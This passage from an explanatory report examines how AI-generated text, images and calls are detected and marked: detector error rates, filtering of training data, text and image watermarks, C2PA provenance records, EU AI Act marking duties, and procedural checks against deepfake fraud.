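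This method doesn't require accusing anyone, and using many words makes it less dependent on any one of them. But it still becomes less accurate over time. The collapses at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer came with the largest vocabulary shifts, so word lists and detectors will tend to fail at the same releases. Changes in human writing cause the opposite error, an overestimate. In the example, if people start using the word in 2% of their own abstracts while the old model is still in use, the estimate rises from 20% to 28%.

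#### Counting what users report

Researchers can count the content that platform users identify as AI-made. Using the notes on X posts, Chrysidis and colleagues classed 1,524 images from 2023 as AI-generated, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. Over the same period, RINE detected a falling share of such images.

These counts don't depend directly on a detector, but they do depend on how many people write notes and what they notice. They cover only images that someone found misleading. They may also be less independent of AI than they look. Chrysidis and colleagues found that note writers increasingly cite AI systems as evidence, often by linking to an answer from Grok, and a version of Grok was among the models whose TPR on these images had declined. If users rely on such answers, their reports will miss the same images.

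### Filtering training data

AI developers have their own reason to want AI text removed from the data they collect. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) cites 2024 research in which models got worse when trained on AI-generated content.

A filter should be judged by the AI-written share of the text it keeps, which is in the last column of the table of abstracts. If 20% of a collection is AI-written, filtering reduces that share to 1% on a typical release and to 16% after a collapse like the one at GPT-5. After a collapse like Muse-Glimmer's, the share stays at 20%.

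The AI text that remains after filtering also comes mostly from the newest models. Suppose a collection contains 100 documents from an older model and 100 from a new one. If the filter catches 95% of the older model's documents and 4% of the new one's, 5 of the older model's documents and 96 of the new one's remain. We can't tell from detection rates whether this does more or less damage than an even mixture would.

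False positives do less harm here than in peer review, because nobody is accused and the developer loses only some usable text. A developer can therefore choose a looser threshold. At a 5% FPR, Nakajima and Mizuno's past-only detector caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites. Filtering at that threshold would leave 10% AI text in the collection instead of 16%, but would discard 40 human documents instead of eight. For Muse-Glimmer, the collection would still contain 18% AI text. Bias between groups remains a concern, since a filter that rejects non-native writers more often will make their writing rarer in the training data.

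Filtering has an advantage over the other uses because the developer can usually repeat it. A developer who keeps the unfiltered collection and the date of each document can filter it again with an updated detector before training the next model. Text known to date from before ChatGPT needs little or no filtering.

### Watermarks

Detectors rely on traces that model makers leave by accident and may remove in the next release without meaning to. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) groups the methods for text into watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging and detection. Only detection works without the model maker's cooperation. The other four need that cooperation, but with it they can work on a new model from the day it is released.

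Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a method based on SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model often has several equally suitable next words and picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine which one it picks. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match it.

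A simplified case shows why length matters. Suppose each choice is between two equally good words, so text written without the key agrees with it half the time. Agreement on all five of five choices would happen by chance in one text in 32, and on all 20 of 20 in about one in a million. Some editing does little to weaken the evidence from a long text, since even 80 agreements out of 100 would happen by chance less than once in a billion.

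A watermark depends on the model having many word choices, so it works poorly on short or factual passages and on most code. It also marks only the words that the model chose. If Claude corrects a few commas in a person's essay, a detector may find nothing, but a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout. A journal that permits AI translation but not AI authorship therefore could not use the watermark to tell a paper Claude translated from one it wrote.

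Each company has its own watermark key, so a missing Claude watermark doesn't indicate whether another company's model wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, though the mark may be unreliable for six older ones when a developer changes the sampling settings. The tool for reading the mark is still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations.

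Watermarks for images, audio and video are further along. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID by May 2026. Anyone can use Google's checking tool, which also covers files from partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*). OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID for images in May. Later updates added SynthID for audio in July and extended OpenAI's provenance work to text in the EU in October.

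Many open-source and independently trained models add no watermark, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. Muse-Glimmer, the model that defeated text detectors most completely, is open-weight, and whoever runs such a model controls how it picks its words. Watermarks may therefore be missing from some of the models for which an alternative to detectors would be most useful.

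A watermark can also become less useful over time, but for different reasons than a detector. It works like a detector with a very low FPR and a TPR that depends on which models people use. If marked models produce 60% of AI text and the mark is readable in 90% of their output, the TPR is 54%. If users switch models and the marked share falls to 30%, the TPR falls to 27%, even though the mark is just as readable. A company can also change its key or close its checking service, which would leave older texts unverifiable.

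### Signed provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for recording a file's origin in metadata. The software that makes or edits the file attaches a cryptographically signed record, so readers can verify who issued it. OpenAI and Anthropic add these records to supported files, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta have adopted the standard for images, audio and video.

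A provenance record can hold more detail than a watermark, and cameras can also sign real photographs. A camera's signature helps anyone who needs to trust a particular picture, because proof that it came from a camera does not depend on knowing what the latest generator can do.

Metadata is easily lost, though. Uploading, resizing, converting or screenshotting a file can remove it, which is why OpenAI combines it with SynthID. When OpenAI's checking tool finds neither signal, it gives no verdict on whether an image came from OpenAI. Readers also need software that still recognises the signer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) emphasises that a valid record establishes where a file came from, not whether its use is honest.

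### What European law requires

Much of this marking responds to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and Article 50(4) requires those who publish deepfakes, or AI text on matters of public interest, to label them. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market. That period has now ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A similar law in California took effect on 2 August, according to the research centre CREATe.

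The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it have a recognised way to show that they comply. It calls for providers to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Google signed, but Massin warned in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) that too many overlapping labels could confuse the people they are meant to help.

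The law leaves gaps that matter for monitoring. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission's final guidelines exempt translations, source code and short outputs from the marking duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters discussed a threshold for text of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, with major providers. A scientific abstract is often only slightly longer than that, and many reviews and posts are shorter.

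Providers also have until 2 February 2027 to make the detection of their watermarks interoperable. Until they do, a journal would have to check each company's mark separately, where it can get access. The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so an institution that relies on marks should expect the rules to change too.

### Checks on identity and process

Other checks don't examine the material, so they need nothing from model makers. A company can call back on a known number before making a payment, ask a question that only the real person could answer, or require a second employee's approval. A journal can ask for drafts and data.

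Ho and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector would not guarantee protection against a deepfake call, because the warning may come too late or the employee may ignore it. They propose measuring the share of attacks a defence stops before the victim acts and the share of genuine calls it leaves undisturbed. They also propose looking for signs of deception in the conversation, such as pressure to skip normal procedures, but have not yet tested how reliably people or models can spot these signs.

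Known cases lend some support to procedural checks. An attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive failed when the target asked a personal question. In a 2026 case in Japan, a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew after the employer required attendance in person. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* describes a third case, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.5 million after a fake video conference in 2024. Arup discovered the fraud only weeks later, when it reconciled its accounts, so that check did not limit the loss. Automated detection played no part in the Ferrari or Arup case, but known cases may understate how useful detectors are, because a call that a detector stopped might never have become public.

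These checks take time, and a platform cannot telephone the author of every post. They can also weaken as shared knowledge becomes public or staff stop following a tedious procedure, and a version history will be weaker evidence if AI systems routinely work through drafts as people do. But a new generator does not suddenly make them ineffective, as it can with a detector.

### Whether to act on a flag

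Help Net Security recommends treating detection as one signal among several. This is clearly right at present for live calls and video evidence, because detectors' error rates are too high and a callback takes little effort compared with the possible loss.

The case for acting on a flag is stronger for text. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution choose the highest FPR it will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then set the detector's threshold to stay below it. Their results for Pangram suggest that a cap of 0.5% is realistic. The NeurIPS organisers add that if editors may never act on a flag, the burden falls on volunteer reviewers, who have to read and check papers that their authors may not have checked themselves.

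Both positions are compatible with the base-rate example. With an FPR of 0.02%, a flag deserves weight even during a collapse, and demanding independent proof every time would protect very few innocent authors. But an FPR that is negligible for one journal can matter at a larger scale. A national school system that screened a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 200 at that rate, and 1,100 at the upper end of the confidence interval. The students affected could be disproportionately non-native speakers.

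The NeurIPS procedure for the 123 uncertain papers seems a better model than the one for the 178 rejections, because a flag led to a request for evidence, which honest authors with a version history could provide. Requesting evidence for the rejected papers too would have meant reading at most 178 more files, and the decisions would have depended less on a false positive rate measured on older writing.

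Jabarian and Imas do not expect their own results to last, and call for routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks. The minimum upkeep behind such an audit depends on the use:

| Use | What can rest on the detector | Minimum upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning an author about a flagged text | The decision to ask, if the FPR is very low | Measure the FPR on recent human text for each main group of writers, and again after every update or change of threshold |
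| Rejecting or penalising on a flag | The decision only with an appeal | The same, plus a check of which permitted uses of AI trigger a flag |
| Clearing an item that has no flag | Nothing, unless the detector has passed a recent test on every model in wide use | Test on release day and suspend the assurance until a retrained version passes |
| Estimating the AI share of a collection | An estimate with a range | Measure the TPR and FPR anew for each reporting period, and rerun older samples through the current version |
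| Comparing fields, groups or countries | A comparison only if both error rates are known for each | Measure the TPR and FPR separately for each group |
| Filtering training data | The removal of text from models the detector has been tested on | Retrain before each major collection, and keep the unfiltered text and its dates |
| Approving payments or confirming identity | An extra warning, never the approval | Practise callbacks and second approvals regularly, whatever the detector's accuracy |
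| Checking for watermarks or signed records | A positive result, as evidence that AI was involved | Keep a current list of which models carry which marks, and revise it at every release |
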